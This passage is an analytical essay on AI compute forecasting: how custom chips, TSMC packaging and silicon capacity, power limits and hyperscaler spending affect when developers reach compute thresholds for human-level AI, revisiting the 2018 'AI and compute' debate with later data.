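The leading developers' compute has grown faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, about fourfold a year. The world's total stock tripled in 2025, to roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold, of which perhaps 16 million were running. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since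 August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year.

The faster rates are more relevant to when the first developer crosses a threshold, so the threefold cut brings that date forward by closer to nine months than fourteen. The slower rate is better for estimating when the world will have enough compute to run such systems widely.

### The dispute over "AI and compute"

The argument over how much hardware prices matter goes back to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It rose 300,000-fold between the image-recognition network AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google's DeepMind. Doubling every two years would have produced a sevenfold increase over the same period. OpenAI credited GPUs and TPUs with part of the growth, but most of it came from researchers paying to use more chips at once. OpenAI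 thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would soon end.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, replied that this growth could continue only as long as someone could pay for it. Compute per experiment was growing tenfold a year, while its price fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (An algebra error makes these times slightly too long. The correct range is 1.05 to 1.3 years, which shortens the results below by at most half a year.) Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. A company prepared to spend $20 billion, roughly the research budget of Google or Amazon at the time, could sustain the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could sustain it for five to six years if it spent 1% of GDP, as it had on the Manhattan Project.

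Carey also applied the date-shift formula to specialised chips. Even hardware that made computation 1,000 times cheaper, on top of the normal trend, would extend the growth by only three to four years. A factor of 1,000 is three factors of ten, and each covers little more than a year of growth.

But Carey left open the possibility that human-level AI was near. If the trend lasted another 3.5 years, the largest experiment would use more compute than a typical estimate for simulating a human brain through 18 years of childhood. That might be enough for human-level AI if the algorithm were as efficient as the brain's.

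Ben Garfinkel drew a more pessimistic conclusion in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*. He pointed out that the new data did not change how much progress AI had made, so if compute had grown faster than people thought, each increase must have achieved less than they thought. The faster growth was also harder to sustain, so he expected progress to slow soon. He noted that people in most fields treat fast-rising research costs as bad news. Drug companies, for example, worry that they spend exponentially more for a steady number of new drugs.

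Garfinkel made an exception for the case where human-level AI needs a certain amount of compute and little else. Faster growth would then bring the date forward, but he doubted that anyone could show convincingly that this is the case. *On AI and Compute*, a 2019 reply to both, modelled capability as compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. It accepted that algorithms must be worse than people had assumed, but denied that this makes human-level AI more distant, since compute might still pass the brain's level before the money ran out.

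### What later spending showed

The 3.4-month doubling in training compute ended almost as soon as OpenAI published it. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* found that the compute used in the largest training runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten doublings. Growth then resumed at a slower pace, which Epoch AI puts at about fivefold a year since 2020 for leading language models. Epoch AI also estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is around 3,000 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, while the old trend would have given more than 100 million times as much.

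Carey was right that spending was the main source of growth in training computation. At an H100's 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, Grok 4's training used about $260 million worth of chips. Carey guessed that AlphaGo Zero's final run cost Google about $3 million. By these estimates, spending rose nearly 90-fold and computation per dollar about 35-fold, so spending accounts for a little over half of the growth, measured in doublings. Both cost estimates are rough, but cheaper hardware clearly mattered more after 2018 than it had during the earlier boom.

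Carey's ceiling on private spending turned out to be too low. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. These sums cover all of the companies' compute, while Carey's $20 billion was for a single experiment, but they still exceed the entire research budgets from which he took his limit. Carey expected budgets to grow past such limits only if AI produced enormous economic gains, and rapidly growing revenue has paid for part of the increase.

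Garfinkel's prediction of a slowdown has been less accurate. Tech Jack Solutions reports that the best models improved by about 8 points a year on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities before early 2024, and by more than 15 points a year since. Training compute was growing about fivefold a year, compared with roughly tenfold in OpenAI's original data. Better algorithms and training methods probably made up the difference. This is a loose test, since the index did not exist in 2018 and a point on it has no fixed meaning.

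Garfinkel's reasoning still holds, and it applies to cheap chips too. If getting from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4 took a 3,000-fold increase in compute, cutting the price to a third would provide about a seventh of that increase on the same budget, measured in doublings.

### When cheaper chips don't mean more chips

The date-shift formula assumes that a developer who pays a third as much per chip gets three times as many chips. Developers can't all do this at once if the factories are already full.

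Besides advanced silicon, AI chips need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of the world's advanced silicon. Packaging and memory therefore limited production that year, and custom chips need both.

Suppose there is enough memory and packaging for another 100,000 chips, which could be either Nvidia B200s or Google TPU v7s. Each of these chips has 192 gigabytes of memory and about 2.3 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so total computing capacity would grow by roughly 230,000 H100-equivalents either way, provided that the two chips also need similar amounts of packaging. Buyers would pay $3 billion to $4 billion for the B200s, while Google would pay $1.2 billion for the TPUs, and most of that difference is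 supplier margin.

A different chip design can raise the total amount of computation if it gets more out of each scarce part. The TPU v6e can do about twice as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory as Nvidia's GB200, but the v6e's memory is too small for many of the jobs large language models now do.

Supply is growing, though not as fast as computing capacity. Epoch AI collected estimates of TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of each year:

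| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 |

If packaging capacity rises steadily within each year, average output doubled in 2025 and grows by about 60% in 2026. For new computing capacity to still grow 2.5-fold, each packaging wafer must carry about 1.6 times as much computing power as the year before, which requires better chips rather than cheaper ones.

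By late 2025, TSMC also lacked the capacity to make enough advanced silicon. C. C. Wei, its chairman and chief executive, said in November that capacity was about three times short of what major customers planned to use, according to Tom's Hardware. In October 2026 the gap was still large, and Wei could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC built more capacity (Zheng, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

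New factories take years to reach volume production. Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a technology, preparing the capacity and reaching high-volume production takes more than five years. Adding capacity for an existing process is quicker. Zhang (2026) reports in *台积电法说会* that a 3-nanometre factory TSMC announced in October 2026 should start volume production in the first half of 2028.

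### Where the savings can go

When parts are scarce, their makers can charge more and so take some of the money that buyers save by avoiding Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026), also based on Epoch AI's data, notes that higher component prices account for about $25 billion of the $190 billion Microsoft planned to invest in its 2026 financial year. This 13% of the budget buys no additional computing power.

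TSMC also has a high gross margin. It was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, above the 60% that Epoch AI estimates for Broadcom on Google's TPUs. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who think TSMC is asserting its bargaining power more openly. A company that designs its own chip relies less on Nvidia but still depends on TSMC.

### Power limits

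An owner whose data centre has no spare electricity can't use a lower chip price to add more chips. The relevant *k* in the formula is then the improvement in speed per watt, and a chip that is cheap for its owner may not be efficient. Epoch AI's data on chip sales allow a comparison:

| Chip | Rated power (watts) | Speed (H100 = 1) | Speed per watt (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
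| TPU v6e | 380 | 0.93 | 1.7 |
| Trainium2 | 500 | 0.67 | 0.9 |

Amazon gets more than four times as much peak computation per dollar from Trainium2 as a buyer gets from H100s, but slightly less per watt. If power were the only limit, switching from H100s to Trainium2 would delay the forecast date slightly, while switching to Google's TPU v6e would bring it forward by about seven months at 2.5-fold growth. Google has little advantage per watt over Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

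Electricity supply has not stopped the leading developers so far. OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power per watt rose by about a third each year, so roughly four-fifths of the doublings in its compute came from using more electricity. OpenAI's own forecast of more than 10 gigawatts in 2027 would require capacity to keep growing at nearly the same pace. The world's AI chips already draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

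### Why lower prices still matter

Buyers' budgets may limit purchases of AI chips before manufacturing capacity does. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output. If these companies have to hold their budgets steady, lower prices will let them buy more chips with the same money.

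If spending stopped rising and only price-performance improved, growth would be slower. Under the formula, a threefold price cut would then bring the forecast date forward by about four years instead of one. Custom chips could therefore matter more after the spending boom than they do now.

Lower prices can bring forward the date when the first developer crosses a threshold, even if the total supply of compute is fixed. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, so cheap TPUs could help one of them take a larger share. A developer whose share tripled would reach its threshold as early as if its chips cost a third as much, while its competitors would fall behind. But Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples, they will hold about 80% within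 five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's.

A second source of chips also limits any one supplier's control over who gets them. Nvidia can choose which customers get its GPUs first, but it can't stop Google from ordering TPUs. How much the second source helps depends on how TSMC divides its capacity. Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* quotes Wei as saying that TSMC does not "play favorites among our customers".

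In the long run, high demand should also increase supply. A commenter on *On AI and Compute* argued in 2019 that manufacturers would build more factories if AI developers were willing to pay for a huge number of processors. TSMC has since built more factories, and raised its planned investment for 2026 to between $60 billion and $64 billion. But this growth comes from customers spending more, so it doesn't show that lower margins would also increase supply.

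### What moves the date more than chip prices

The same formula puts other uncertainties on the same scale. All the figures below assume that available compute grows 2.5-fold a year:

| Change | Factor | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Custom chips at their late-2026 share | 1.18 | 2 months earlier |
| All buyers pay a third as much | 3 | 1.2 years earlier |
| One year of threefold progress in algorithms | 3 | 1.2 years earlier |
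| Training's share of a fleet falls from 50% to 20% | 2.5 | 1 year later |
| The threshold is ten times higher | 10 | 2.5 years later |

A year of algorithmic progress at the recent pace helps developers as much as a one-time threefold price cut. Epoch AI also finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a threefold saving on chips equals between two and six months of the usual fall in running costs. Cheaper chips may also speed up algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. The formula ignores this effect.

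Most of a developer's compute does not go into its largest training run. At 40% utilisation, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have completed a run of Grok 4's size in about nine days. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) discusses press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went neither to final training runs nor to serving users, which leaves experiments and other research. Serving users is likely to take a growing share. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. A company that uses more of its chips to serve paying customers delays its next large run, although the revenue may pay for more chips later.

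The largest uncertainty is how much computation human-level AI requires. The estimates Carey used for the computing speed needed to simulate a brain ranged from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. At 2.5-fold annual growth, going from the bottom of that range to the top would take 29 years. At the middle estimate of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, 18 years of computation comes to about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost exactly what xAI used to train Grok 4. Human-level AI did not follow immediately, so either that estimate was too low or the algorithms were less efficient than the brain's. If the true requirement is three times higher than the estimate, the difference cancels the entire gain from a threefold price cut.
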